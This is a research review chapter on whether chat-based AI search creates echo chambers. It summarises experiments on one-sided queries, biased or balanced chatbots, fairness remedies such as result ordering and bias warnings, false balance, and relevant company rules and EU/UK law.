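In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose the content of the answers. In a real chat, users write their own questions, and the wording can already favour one side. If the answers then mostly repeat and strengthen what a user already believes, that user is in an *echo chamber*.

Warnings about echo chambers in chat search often combine three separate claims. There is fair evidence for the first, that people ask narrower, more one-sided questions in a chat than in a search box. The evidence for the second, that chat strengthens the attitudes they already hold, is mixed and comes mainly from systems built to agree with the user. There is hardly any evidence for the third, that chat makes the public more divided.

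### Web search compared with chat search

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) ran the best-known test, an early one, on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, they asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic and write a short essay about it. The topics were universal health care, student loan forgiveness, and federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit cooperation with immigration authorities.

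Forty people used a web search engine, 38 used a chat system, and 37 used the same chat system with source links. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. Participants had to enter at least three queries.

Two researchers sorted the queries without knowing which system each came from. A query about the benefits of funding sanctuary cities counted as confirming if the participant supported them. Each participant's score was the percentage of confirming queries minus the percentage of opposing queries, which favoured the other side. Someone with three confirming queries and two opposing ones would score 20%.

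Participants rated their attitude on a six-point scale before and after the search. They then read two new articles, one for each side, and rated how far they agreed with each, how much they trusted it and how extreme it seemed. Sharma and colleagues treated a bigger gap between the two articles' ratings as a sign of polarisation.

| Measure | Web search | Chat | Chat with source links |
|---|---|---|---|
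| Confirming minus opposing queries | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Attitude shift towards own side | +0.03 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Confirming minus opposing sentences in the essay | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Extra trust in the article on own side | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Extra extremeness of the article on own side | −0.53 | −1.11 | −1.08 |

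Chat users asked more one-sided questions (d = 0.76 without source links and 0.60 with them), but the difference was only about half a query per person, and roughly three quarters of all queries took neither side. Source links made no difference, perhaps because people clicked on fewer than one per session.

Attitudes and essays didn't differ between the systems, so the evidence for polarisation comes from people's responses to the two articles. Chat users favoured the article that supported their own side by about a point more than web searchers did (d = 0.63 and 0.78). The trust gap was clearly larger only for chat with links, and the difference in extremeness could be due to chance.

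Sharma and colleagues conclude that the one-sided questions caused this polarisation, but they didn't test that link. The web searchers had opened an average of 3.3 articles that disagreed with them, while most chat users had read only the system's summaries. People who have just read several opposing articles might find a new one more reasonable, whatever questions they had asked.

Counting queries also misses the choice web searchers make when they click on a result. About 58% of the one-sided articles they opened agreed with them. When chat users read one-sided answers, they spent about 60% of that time on answers that agreed with them. These measures aren't equivalent, but they suggest that *selective exposure*, the habit of reading mainly what one agrees with, may have been about as strong in both formats.

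### Chat systems that take sides

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues recruited another 148 people and gave each a chat system biased either towards or against their view. These systems could retrieve only neutral documents and documents supporting one side, and had instructions to favour that side. The comparison group was the 75 people who had used the neutral chat systems in the first experiment.

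| Measure | System agreed | Neutral system | System disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming minus opposing queries | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Attitude shift towards own side | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Confirming minus opposing sentences in the essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Extra trust in the article on own side | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
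| Extra extremeness of the article on own side | −1.63 | −1.09 | −1.03 |

People whose system agreed with them asked far more one-sided questions than people with a neutral system (d = 1.01) or a disagreeing one (d = 1.19). The comparison with the disagreeing system is more reliable, because people in the neutral group took part earlier and weren't randomly assigned alongside the others.

People's attitudes also moved slightly towards their own side when the system agreed with them. The difference from the neutral group narrowly missed statistical significance (d = 0.39, p = 0.053). Most of the other differences between these two groups were also borderline, but all were in the same direction.

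A system that opposed people's views didn't make their questions more balanced or change their attitudes. It did seem to make their essays more balanced, but they may simply have written down the arguments they had just read. People noticed the bias when the system opposed their views, but those whose system supported their views rated it as hardly more biased than the neutral one. Bias in favour of the user's views may therefore be harder to detect.

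These systems were much more biased than an ordinary chat system is likely to be by accident. The experiment shows what could happen if a company built a search tool to please its users, or if a model inferred their opinions and began to agree with them.

### How a question could narrow a conversation

Someone who asks a chat system "Why is renewable energy inefficient?" might have typed "renewable energy efficiency" into a search box. The full question assumes that renewable energy is inefficient, so it reveals an opinion that the keywords would not.

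The answer may then adopt the question's framing. A system that simply answers "why" might explain that a typical solar panel turns only about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity. That is true, but it doesn't show much about whether solar power is worth building, because sunlight is free.

This answer fits what the user already thought, so the user may not ask for the other side. The next question then builds on that answer, for example "So why do governments subsidise it?", which treats the inefficiency as settled. Many chat systems, including Sharma's, also feed the earlier conversation back into the model, so the wording of the first question can keep affecting later answers.

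Some evidence suggests that people reveal more of their opinions in a chat than when they use a search engine, and write more as they would to a friend. One participant in Sharma's experiments began a question by calling American colleges overpriced and greedy. Another replied to the system, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

The system's own searches can add to the narrowing. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the queries chat systems write become increasingly specific, and Xiao and Yu's experiment showed that these queries can repeat a user's mistaken belief.

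The evidence is weakest for the claim that agreement discourages further questions. Sharma's participants asked an average of 3.65 questions when the system agreed with them and 3.88 when it disagreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone had to ask at least three questions, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would otherwise have stopped sooner.

Whether people check a chatbot's answers may also depend on the person. *The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment in which 199 people got help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time and were able to check its answers elsewhere. Some always checked and others never did, and their existing trust in chatbots mattered more than the properties of the answer. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm and friendly. The questions were factual, so the experiment doesn't show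 whether people check less when an answer supports their opinions.

No study in this report has followed the whole loop through a long conversation. Each step is plausible, but the loop stops if the system's answer challenges the premise or the user asks for opposing views.

### Narrow search terms

People also ask one-sided questions outside chat. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how people's beliefs shape their searches and how those searches then shape their beliefs.

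They first asked 768 people to write a search term for each of six topics, including caffeine, nuclear energy and crime rates. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. The lean correlated only weakly with people's prior beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). When another group chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of that group said they had wanted to confirm their beliefs, so people may narrow their searches without meaning to.

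Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to search Google for either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and the two groups ended up with different beliefs. The same happened on all six topics, with effects from d = 0.29 to 1.39. In a check on the caffeine study, people who saw identical results under different search terms ended up with the same beliefs, so the difference came from the results and not from the wording of the term.

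In a similar study, 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of these narrow queries. Again, their beliefs shifted in the direction of the query, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. The effect was about the same as with Google for gas prices (0.53 against 0.54), larger for crime rates (0.53 against 0.29) and much smaller for nuclear energy (0.50 against 1.39). The Google and ChatGPT studies used separate groups, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that chat answers follow the question more than ordinary results do. The ChatGPT study also used GPT-3.5, an older model than the one Sharma and colleagues used.

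Studies that assign search terms exaggerate the effect on ordinary users, because every participant gets a one-sided term. The most realistic study let some people search for information on caffeine in their own words and gave others the term "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point of prior belief went with 0.64 extra points of belief afterwards for people using their own terms, compared with 0.55 for those given the broad term. The direction of people's own search terms accounted for only about 7% of the link between earlier and later beliefs. Most of the link would have existed anyway, since people rarely abandon a belief after one search.

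### What happens when the results are broader

Leung and Urminsky found that asking people to search again helped little, but prompting them beforehand to imagine the opposite search roughly halved the effect of a narrow search term, from 1.67 points to 0.87. The researchers then tried changing the search results.

In one study, 770 people wrote their own search term about how age affects thinking. Some saw Google's results for that term, and others saw a mix of positive and negative results. Those who saw the mix ended up 0.60 points more positive about ageing. A study on caffeine alternated results from the person's own search with results from a broad one. It also found a more positive view, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.036).

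In the chatbot version, 793 participants also asked about age and mental abilities. One chatbot had instructions to give the most relevant and accurate answer, the other to give a balanced answer with pros and cons, and both kept their answers to about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer were again more positive, by 0.58 points (d ≈ 0.4). In all of these studies, people found the broader information just as useful and relevant as the narrower information.

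This is good evidence that a small change to a chatbot's instructions can change what people believe. It is less clear that broader answers weaken the influence of earlier beliefs, because these comparisons show only that the average moved in one direction. If broad answers tend to mention more good things about ageing, they would make everyone more positive, including people who were already too positive. A balanced answer is also not always more accurate. If most mental abilities decline with age, giving equal space to both sides could mislead people.

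Some systems already broaden questions. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons". It didn't do this consistently, and they still found the narrow search effect when people used it to look up caffeine.

### Searching for concert tickets

A newer paper, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026), uses the phrase "echo chamber" in a quite different sense. Allu and Kagan copied about 4,000 New York events from the ticket site Ticketmaster and asked 362 local residents to find the one they would most like to attend. Participants had either menus and a search box, a chat system, or both. One in 20 won either a ticket to their chosen event or money, which gave all participants a reason to choose carefully.

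The catalogue had three categories: music, sports, and arts and theatre. Chat users searched an average of 1.10 of them, compared with 1.87 for people with menus and 1.62 for people with both. Chat users also searched more often for things the catalogue didn't contain. One asked for food-related events, though a menu would have shown that there were none.

Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber because the results reflected what people already expected to find. They say this differs from the term's usual meaning in news and social media. No opinions were involved, and a person who looks only at concerts hasn't become more convinced that concerts are better than plays.

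The experiment suggests a cause of narrow questions other than confirmation bias. An empty chat box doesn't show people what they could ask for, so they ask for what they already have in mind. Something similar could happen when people ask about a debated topic. Someone who has never heard that solar panels can share land with crops won't ask about it, but might come across it in a list of ten links.

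Narrow searching seemed to matter most for people who were just browsing. Among those with no particular event in mind, chat users valued their chosen event about $16 less than menu users did. Among people looking for something specific, the two groups showed no clear difference. Allu and Kagan also found no clear difference between an older model and two newer ones. This leaves open whether better models could help, because all three received the same list of events and differed only in how they wrote the reply.

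People search less broadly in chat partly because changing topics takes more effort. Moving from music to sports takes one click in a menu but a new message in a chat. Adding the menu back restored most of the breadth, so chat seems to narrow a search mainly when it is the only tool.

### A newer comparison that finds no difference

*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent counterpart to Sharma's comparison of web and chat search, found almost no difference between the two. In the preregistered experiment, 194 people used either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to research whether to ban bottled water, whether social media is good for society, whether more people should become vegetarian, or whether students should wear school uniforms. Before and after their research, they listed arguments for and against and explained their own position.

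Chat users listed an average of 2.77 new arguments, and search users listed 2.58. The two groups' explanations scored almost the same for reasoning, at 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4. The researchers had predicted that chat users would do worse on both measures.

| Attitude after the session | Chat | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Stronger | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Weaker | 12.2% | 11.5% |
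| Switched sides | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Chat therefore didn't strengthen attitudes more than search did. This part of the analysis was exploratory, however, and a small difference could have gone unnoticed because each percentage point stands for about one person and the researchers planned their sample to detect only moderate effects.

Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether the questions were one-sided, so their result doesn't contradict Sharma's finding about queries. People may still ask narrower questions but get answers broad enough to make up for it. Both tools generally gave participants comprehensive information on their topic. The topics are old and familiar, and 70% of participants lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, so the result may not apply to heated political questions in the United States.

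In two direct comparisons, this one and Sharma's first experiment, neutral chat systems left attitudes no stronger than web search did. But the older study found a larger gap in how people judged new articles, and nobody seems to have repeated that test with a current model.

### Chat that moves people away from their views

Chat can also weaken existing views. The pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots described earlier moved opposing voters a few points towards the candidate each chatbot supported. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their view than in other chatbots, but it shifted their opinions the most. Sharma's disagreeing system had no such effect. One possible reason is that its users were looking for information for an essay and could steer the conversation with their own questions, while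 a chatbot designed to argue is harder to steer.

How strongly people hold their views may also affect how easily a chatbot persuades them. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested persuasive chatbots on 336 people and found that those with moderate views seemed easier to convince. People with more extreme views sometimes held firmly to them when the chatbot disagreed. This contrast comes from reading the conversations, so it is tentative and needs further testing.

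Other experiments used chatbots to try to reduce hostility between political camps. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that people felt less hostile and saw the parties as closer together after talking to chatbots that defied their expectations about partisans, though their own positions on the issues hardly changed. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that talking to a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party reduced animosity among Democrats and Republicans.

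Researchers designed all these chatbots to challenge people's views, and few users would choose such a chatbot for themselves. The experiments show that a conversation can pull people away from their existing views, so chat doesn't always reinforce them, but they don't show how ordinary chat search affects those views.

### A wider range of news topics

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on narrowing, which covered 37,561 *Washington Post* readers who used the site's search box in October and early November 2024. All could search the same archive, but 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five articles.

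Readers with AI answers got information on a wider range of topics. On a measure that counts four equally read topics as 4, the average rose from 4.58 to 5.55. They also got 69% more information on the topics that most readers follow, so the site's audience had more in common. They searched 29% more often, which suggests that ready-made answers did not end their curiosity.

Much of this increase comes from how Lee and colleagues counted. They treated every AI answer on the screen as information consumed, whether or not anyone read it, and gave it the average topics of the articles it cited. An answer based on five articles will usually cover more topics than one article. When they counted only the articles people opened, the range of topics per reader did not differ significantly. So AI answers offered more variety and didn't narrow what people opened, but it's unclear how much of the extra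 variety readers took in.

People can also read about many topics while seeing a narrow range of opinions. Someone who reads about energy, crime and immigration only from one political side would score as very diverse on this measure. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that AI answers confine people to a few subjects, but it doesn't test whether people see both sides of any subject.

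By contrast, *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that AI answers had less variety than traditional results in every category of information, across 2.8 million search results collected in 2024 and 2025. This could keep individual users from seeing minority views. But if a system gives everyone much the same answer, it should make people's information more alike, which is nearly the opposite of sorting them into separate echo chambers.

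### A more divided public

Some individuals' attitudes can strengthen without dividing the public, which would require people on opposite sides to move further apart on average. An experiment has to compare whole groups to detect that shift.

Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) come closest to doing this in *DeliberationBench*. They recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss public policy with one of six models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group chatted about travel. The policy conversations averaged about ten minutes. Participants rated proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and voting rules from 0 to 10 before and after their conversations.

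Opinions spread out slightly after the policy conversations. The standard deviation, a measure of how far apart people's answers are, rose by about 0.1 points, but the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew by only 0.03 points, well within the range of chance, so any extra spread seems to have come mainly from differences within the parties.

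Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier "deliberative polls", in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. On the same proposals, the polls narrowed the gap between the parties by 0.31 points. The chat conversations moved average opinions in broadly similar directions but did not bring the parties closer together.

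This test covered one short discussion, not months of searching. Participants also got a ready-made opening message, which they could edit, so their own one-sided wording had less chance to shape the conversation. A small effect could still build up over hundreds of chats and divide people, but so far that is speculation.

People who use AI for politics may also have fewer occasions to look for agreement than the experiments suggest. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finding information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of users' messages in political conversations. Someone who wants help with a benefits form has little reason to look for agreement, although "finding information" would also include a person who asks why renewable energy is inefficient.

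## Presenting several views fairly in one answer

Designers of systems that answer debated questions have to decide which views an answer includes, how much space each gets and which comes first. Researchers have tested several ways of making search fairer, but mostly on lists of links, where they can reorder, label or hide separate results. Some of these methods are better suited than others to a single written answer.

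### Alternating results and bias alerts

The largest test of remedies replicated the search engine manipulation effect with 3,600 people. Epstein and colleagues used Britain's 2015 election and collected 15 web pages favouring David Cameron and 15 favouring Ed Miliband. Two groups each saw all the pages for one candidate above all the pages for the other. A control group saw a list that alternated between the candidates.

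A third of the participants got no warning. Another third saw a banner above the results. In the biased groups, this banner named the candidate that the ranking favoured. The rest saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate that result favoured.

| Warning | VMP | Gap between the two biased groups after searching (11-point scale) | Showed awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
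| None | 39.0% | 2.71 | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 1.70 | 21.5% |
| Banner and marks | 13.8% | 0.75 | 23.4% |

If about half the people preferred the favoured candidate at the start, these vote manipulation power (VMP) figures mean net changes of about 20, 11 and 7 people in 100. The warnings therefore removed much but not all of the effect.

Fewer than a quarter of people showed awareness of a bias that a banner had just described, but the researchers again counted only people who complained about it. Without a warning, people who noticed the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than the rest (67.9% against 36.8%), as in the earlier ranking experiments. With the banner, those who noticed it seemed to shift less than the rest (16.7% against 23.6%), though the margins of error overlap. Noticing a bias may protect people only when they also see a clear warning of its direction.

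The marks also increased clicks and reading time around the sixteenth result, where the list switched to the other candidate. So the marks probably helped partly by showing people where to find the other side.

Epstein and colleagues report that only the alternating list removed the effect completely. This is nearly true by definition, because the effect is a shift towards the candidate the ranking favours, and an alternating list favours neither. The result doesn't show that the order had no influence on individuals. The alternating list also still leaned slightly towards Cameron on the researchers' measure, scoring 0.39 in his favour, compared with 2.86 for the list designed to favour him.

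Alternation is easy to copy in a composed answer. Alerts make less sense there, because a company that knew its answer was one-sided could rewrite it instead of adding a banner. Alerts would be more useful from an outsider. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that rates results and displays alerts. The extension would have to judge bias correctly, a task four human raters did in advance for the experiment.

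Vague warnings seem to do little. Epstein and colleagues describe a study by Ludolph and colleagues in which people searched for information on vaccination and saw equal numbers of results for and against it. A general warning about misleading information had little or no effect on what they knew or thought, unless clear factual information came with it. Many chatbots display a line saying that they can make mistakes, which is at least as vague.

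### Labelling or hiding results that people agree with

Other remedies aim to reduce users' confirmation bias instead of changing how the system ranks results. In *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) recruited people with firm views on one of four topics, such as whether homework is beneficial or whether people should become vegetarian. Each participant saw 12 results, six for each side.

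In two studies, researchers hid four results, each behind a warning about confirmation bias that advised choosing something else and had a button to reveal the result. The hidden results agreed with the participant's view in one group and were chosen at random in another. The first study, originally reported in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, had 282 participants. The second had 307 and added groups who saw the warning with no results hidden.

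| Page | Share of clicks on agreeing results: first study | Share of clicks on agreeing results: second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 58% | 53% |
| Agreeing results hidden behind a warning | 34% | 34% |
| Agreeing results visible, with a warning | – | 41% |
| Random results hidden behind a warning | 55% | 56% |

Hiding results changed what people read, but probably not because it made them think. In the second study, 56% of the people with hidden results never revealed any. Even when the hidden results were chosen at random, so the warning often made no sense, 65% never looked. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, and prefer warnings that leave all results visible.

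That is a sensible preference, but the evidence for visible warnings is weaker. The drop from 53% to 41% is about 2.4 standard errors, which is only suggestive in a comparison of five groups. Rieger and colleagues also argue that visible warnings put people off results that agreed with their views but not random ones, which would mean people were using their judgement. This difference missed the strict threshold they had set (p = 0.02, against 0.005).

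The second study found no effect of any of these pages on attitudes, though with about 60 people in each group it could have missed a small one. Among people the researchers had excluded for not clicking on anything, views weakened by 1.01 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.84 points among those who clicked. Much of the change may therefore come from reading titles and extracts, or just from answering the same question twice.

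A simpler option is to label every result as against, neutral or in favour, with no warning. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* reports that such labels led people to open more varied results but didn't systematically change their opinions.

In a composed answer, hiding would mean leaving out the arguments the user already accepts. The system would first have to guess the user's opinion, and the answer would be one-sided in favour of the opposing view. Labels are easier to adapt. Headings such as "The case for" and "The case against" let readers find the other side quickly, much as the marks did in the election experiment.

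### Which view comes first

Suppose a written answer has four paragraphs of equal length, the first two for view A and the last two for view B. In the eye-tracking study by Allawati and colleagues, people looked at the first four links under an AI Overview for 99.5, 70.0, 55.1 and 47.5 milliseconds per word. If we use these times as rough weights for the four paragraphs, view A gets 169.5 of the total 272.1, or about 62% of the attention.

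| Order | View A's share of attention | View A's share if A and B swap places | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 62.3% | 37.7% | 24.6 points |
| ABAB | 56.8% | 43.2% | 13.6 points |
| ABBA | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8.0 points |

Alternating the views nearly halves the gap, and the ABBA order cuts it by about two thirds. No order of four equal paragraphs gives each side exactly half.

If a system puts view A first for a random half of users and view B first for the rest, the two views get equal attention on average, but not necessarily from each user. Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024) varied the order this way in *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, an experiment with 255 people. In their balanced condition, results for and against alternated, starting with a randomly chosen side.

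Each user still gets only one order, so with the ABBA pattern a person who asks once gives view A either 54% or 46% of their attention. For an election this may be good enough, because small slants in opposite directions roughly cancel out in the total vote. That cancelling doesn't help someone who reads one answer while deciding whether to have an operation. By varying the order at random, a company could also compare users who saw each order and find out how much the order matters.

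Designers could also adjust paragraph length. In an answer with two equally long paragraphs, the first would get 59% of the attention, so the second would get about 70% as much as the first. Making the second paragraph 42% longer would roughly even this out, because 70% × 1.42 is about 99%. Some readers would probably take the extra length as a sign that the answer favours that side.

These numbers may overstate the problem because they come from separate links, and people may read the paragraphs of a single text more evenly. Looking at an argument for longer also doesn't mean accepting it. In the experiment with 255 people, attitude change depended on how strongly people held their views beforehand and how much they favoured results that agreed with them. Rieger and colleagues found no direct effect of the ranking.

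The same weights suggest that the share of space matters more than the order. If A has three paragraphs and B has one, A gets 63% of the attention even when B comes first, slightly more than A gets in a balanced answer with the order that favours it most. A designer should therefore check how much of the answer each side gets before checking the order.

### Chatbots that argue both sides

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* compared a balanced chatbot with one that always opposed the user and one that always agreed. The study had 83 participants. Opinions changed among 31% of those who talked to the balanced chatbot, 59% of those who talked to the opposing one and 33% of those who talked to the agreeing one. With fewer than 30 people in each group, only the difference between the balanced and opposing chatbots was statistically significant.

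The balanced chatbot therefore moved opinions no more than the agreeing one did. Someone can hear a fair account of both sides and reasonably keep the same view, so this isn't necessarily a failure. Counting changed opinions doesn't measure whether people understood the other side better. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, for example, people whose chat system opposed their views wrote more balanced essays even though their attitudes didn't change.

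Questions with a right answer allow a better test of whether presenting opposing views helps people judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with help from either a single AI adviser or two who argued against each other. People who followed a debate judged the claims more accurately, and their confidence matched their accuracy better, even if they had strong prior beliefs. Fewer people abandoned a correct belief after a debate than after consulting a single adviser.

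The debates were compared with a fairly weak alternative. A single adviser in this kind of experiment argues for one side, which may be the wrong one, and nobody points out the mistakes. The result shows that hearing an opponent helps protect people against a one-sided adviser, but not that two opposing voices are better than a single careful summary of the evidence, which is what most AI answers try to be.

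People may also fail to notice when a system broadens what they hear. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that added missing arguments to group discussions. In both of its studies, participants expressed more distinct arguments themselves, even when the bot was openly labelled as an AI moderator. But they didn't rate their discussions as more open to a wide range of views. Companies that rely on user ratings could easily conclude that a more balanced answer had no effect.

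### Telling a model to read both sides

A model has to find two views before it can present them. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a user's mistaken hunch made six of nine models less accurate. The researchers then tried telling the model either to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen or to search explicitly for evidence against its leading answer.

The results varied a lot between models. The two GPT-5.6 models became more accurate as they found or opened more documents that contradicted the user. Telling Qwen3-Next to read both sides made little difference, but telling it to look for opposing evidence raised its accuracy by 23.0 points. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points from the second instruction but opened opposing documents only 1.5 points more often, so it may have used what it found differently. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents 7.0 points more often and became 10.5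 points less accurate.

Developers who add an instruction like this should therefore test each model's answers, because the number of opposing sources a model opens does not reliably show whether the instruction worked. An instruction that improves one model's answers can make another's worse.

Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and their questions were about invented people and events, with one correct answer each. Researchers can't score accuracy on a question like whether students should wear uniforms. They would have to measure how much of the answer each side gets and whether people on each side recognise their own arguments in it. Leung and Urminsky found in experiments that asking a chatbot for pros and cons can change what its readers believe, but they didn't test whether the two sides found the answer fair.

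### Spoken answers

Headings and parallel columns don't work in speech, and every extra view takes time. Versteeg and Hauff tested this in a small student project, *Presenting Web Search Results over a Speech-Only Channel with Minimal Cognitive Load* (2020). They recruited 40 people to try three voice assistants, and 21 completed the study properly. One assistant gave a short reply from a single source, another presented a single source as questions and answers, and the third combined several sources.

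| Assistant | Average length of reply (characters) | Average rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single source, one reply | 218 | 53.2 |
| Single source, question and answer | 247 | 49.1 |
| Several sources, one reply | 1,091 | 39.4 |

Participants liked the assistant with several sources least, and Versteeg and Hauff recommend it only as a fallback when the best single result probably isn't relevant. Its replies were about five times as long as the others and often took most of a minute to read aloud, so people may have disliked the length rather than the mix of sources. The assigned topics were the achievements of the Hubble telescope and disasters in transport tunnels, where additional sources mostly add detail. On a debated question, people may hear the other side only if the answer includes a second source.

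Versteeg and Hauff also tried to measure mental effort by having people click on a red dot while they listened. Reaction times did not differ between the assistants. In the published ratings, however, the short single-source assistant scored about 10 points higher than the one with several sources when people only listened, and about 17 points higher when they also clicked on the dot. Long answers may be more annoying to someone who is cooking or driving, but with 21 people this pattern could be due to chance.

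A spoken answer can include two views and still be short. An assistant could answer the question about obesity with "Doctors disagree about this. The American Medical Association calls obesity a disease. Critics call it a risk factor for other diseases. Which side would you like to hear more about?" At 182 characters, this reply is shorter than the average single-source reply in the experiment.

Listeners who hear in the opening sentence that a second view is coming are less likely to treat the first as the whole answer. The closing question offers both sides in neutral terms. If it were "Would you like to know more?", listeners wouldn't know which side the extra information supported, and many would say no. Versteeg and Hauff found no significant difference between the ratings for single replies and for the question-and-answer style, so some listeners may accept an answer in stages. Individual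 preferences differed a lot.

Naming sources aloud takes only a few words, but it can bias an answer towards one view. The example names a respected medical body for one view and only "critics" for the other, which makes the first sound more authoritative. The assistant should also name a comparable organisation on the other side, unless none exists, in which case the imbalance reflects a real difference in who supports each view.

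The best order for text may not suit speech. In the ABBA pattern, view A comes both first and last. That is a reasonable compromise for readers, who pay less attention as they go down the page. But if listeners give extra weight to the last thing they hear, as some research on surveys suggests, A would gain from both positions. Until someone tests this, the safest choice is to keep spoken answers to one short point for each side and vary which comes first. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether signposts, spoken source names or an offer to give the other side affect people's opinions.

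### When equal space misleads

All these remedies assume that the two sides deserve similar treatment. On many questions they don't, and treating them equally creates *false balance*. Suppose 18 of 20 good trials find that a treatment doesn't work. If an answer spends one paragraph on those 18 trials and an equally long one on the other two, a reader who judges by the space each side gets will think the evidence is evenly split.

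In *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger and colleagues distinguish extremely one-sided topics, such as whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, from topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, such as whether to legalise recreational drugs. Alternating the views makes sense for drug laws, but it would give a minority position on the causes of climate change far more weight than the evidence justifies.

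User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an answer presents several views fairly. *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* tested chatbots that present mainstream and alternative views on subjects such as climate change. The larger of its two studies compared 84 people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories with 93 less inclined to, and both groups responded positively. This is encouraging for efforts to reach people who distrust mainstream news, because they may refuse to use a system that immediately dismisses their view. But people can like and trust an answer that leaves them with a mistaken idea of the evidence.

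An answer can include both views and how much support each has. "Eighteen of 20 trials found no benefit" takes very little space and corrects any impression that the two views have similar support. This is probably better than leaving out the minority view, since someone who has already heard about the two positive trials will want to know why they don't settle the matter. It may not work perfectly, because readers might remember the arguments and forget the numbers.

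The harder problem is deciding which questions are open. Expert agreement is the obvious test, and it works well for a question like whether melatonin helps with jet lag. But experts are sometimes wrong, and a system that always follows the current consensus could make their mistakes last longer. Public disagreement is a worse test, because a well-funded campaign can create it. If a search company makes the choice, a few employees, or a model they trained, decide for billions of people which disputes count as legitimate.

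Many debated questions also combine facts with values. Whether towns should add fluoride to drinking water depends on whether a given dose harms anyone, which is a matter of evidence. It also depends on whether a council should treat everyone's water without their individual consent, which more evidence can't settle. A good answer could address these parts separately, describing the health risks in proportion to the evidence and giving the serious positions on consent similar space.

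Even this doesn't remove the judgement completely. People disagree about which positions are serious, and some questions are neither clearly factual nor clearly about values. For example, whether obesity is a disease depends partly on what "disease" means. Many questions also have more than two sides, so an answer that gives only a case for and a case against can leave out a compromise that most people would prefer.

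### Developers' rules and the law

AI companies already make some of these judgements in the rules they publish for their models. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to describe significant views fairly, explain how much support each has and give each attention according to that support. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

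In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for balanced information on genuinely contested questions but warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. Both companies therefore reject equal space as a general rule, and both leave the model to work out which questions are contested. Published rules show only what a company intends, so outsiders still have to check the answers, ideally by asking the same debated question many times and recording which side comes first and how much space each gets.

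European Union law deals with this only indirectly. The AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. The Digital Services Act requires very large search engines, including Google Search, to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections. That duty could cover AI answers that consistently favoured one party. Neither law specifies how much space an answer should give each view.

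In the UK, broadcasters must treat political controversies with due impartiality, but search engines and chatbots have no equivalent duty. The Online Safety Act covers AI tools that search the web, but its main duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. The authority can now set rules for Google's conduct there, but the purpose of this power is to protect competition, not to balance opinions.

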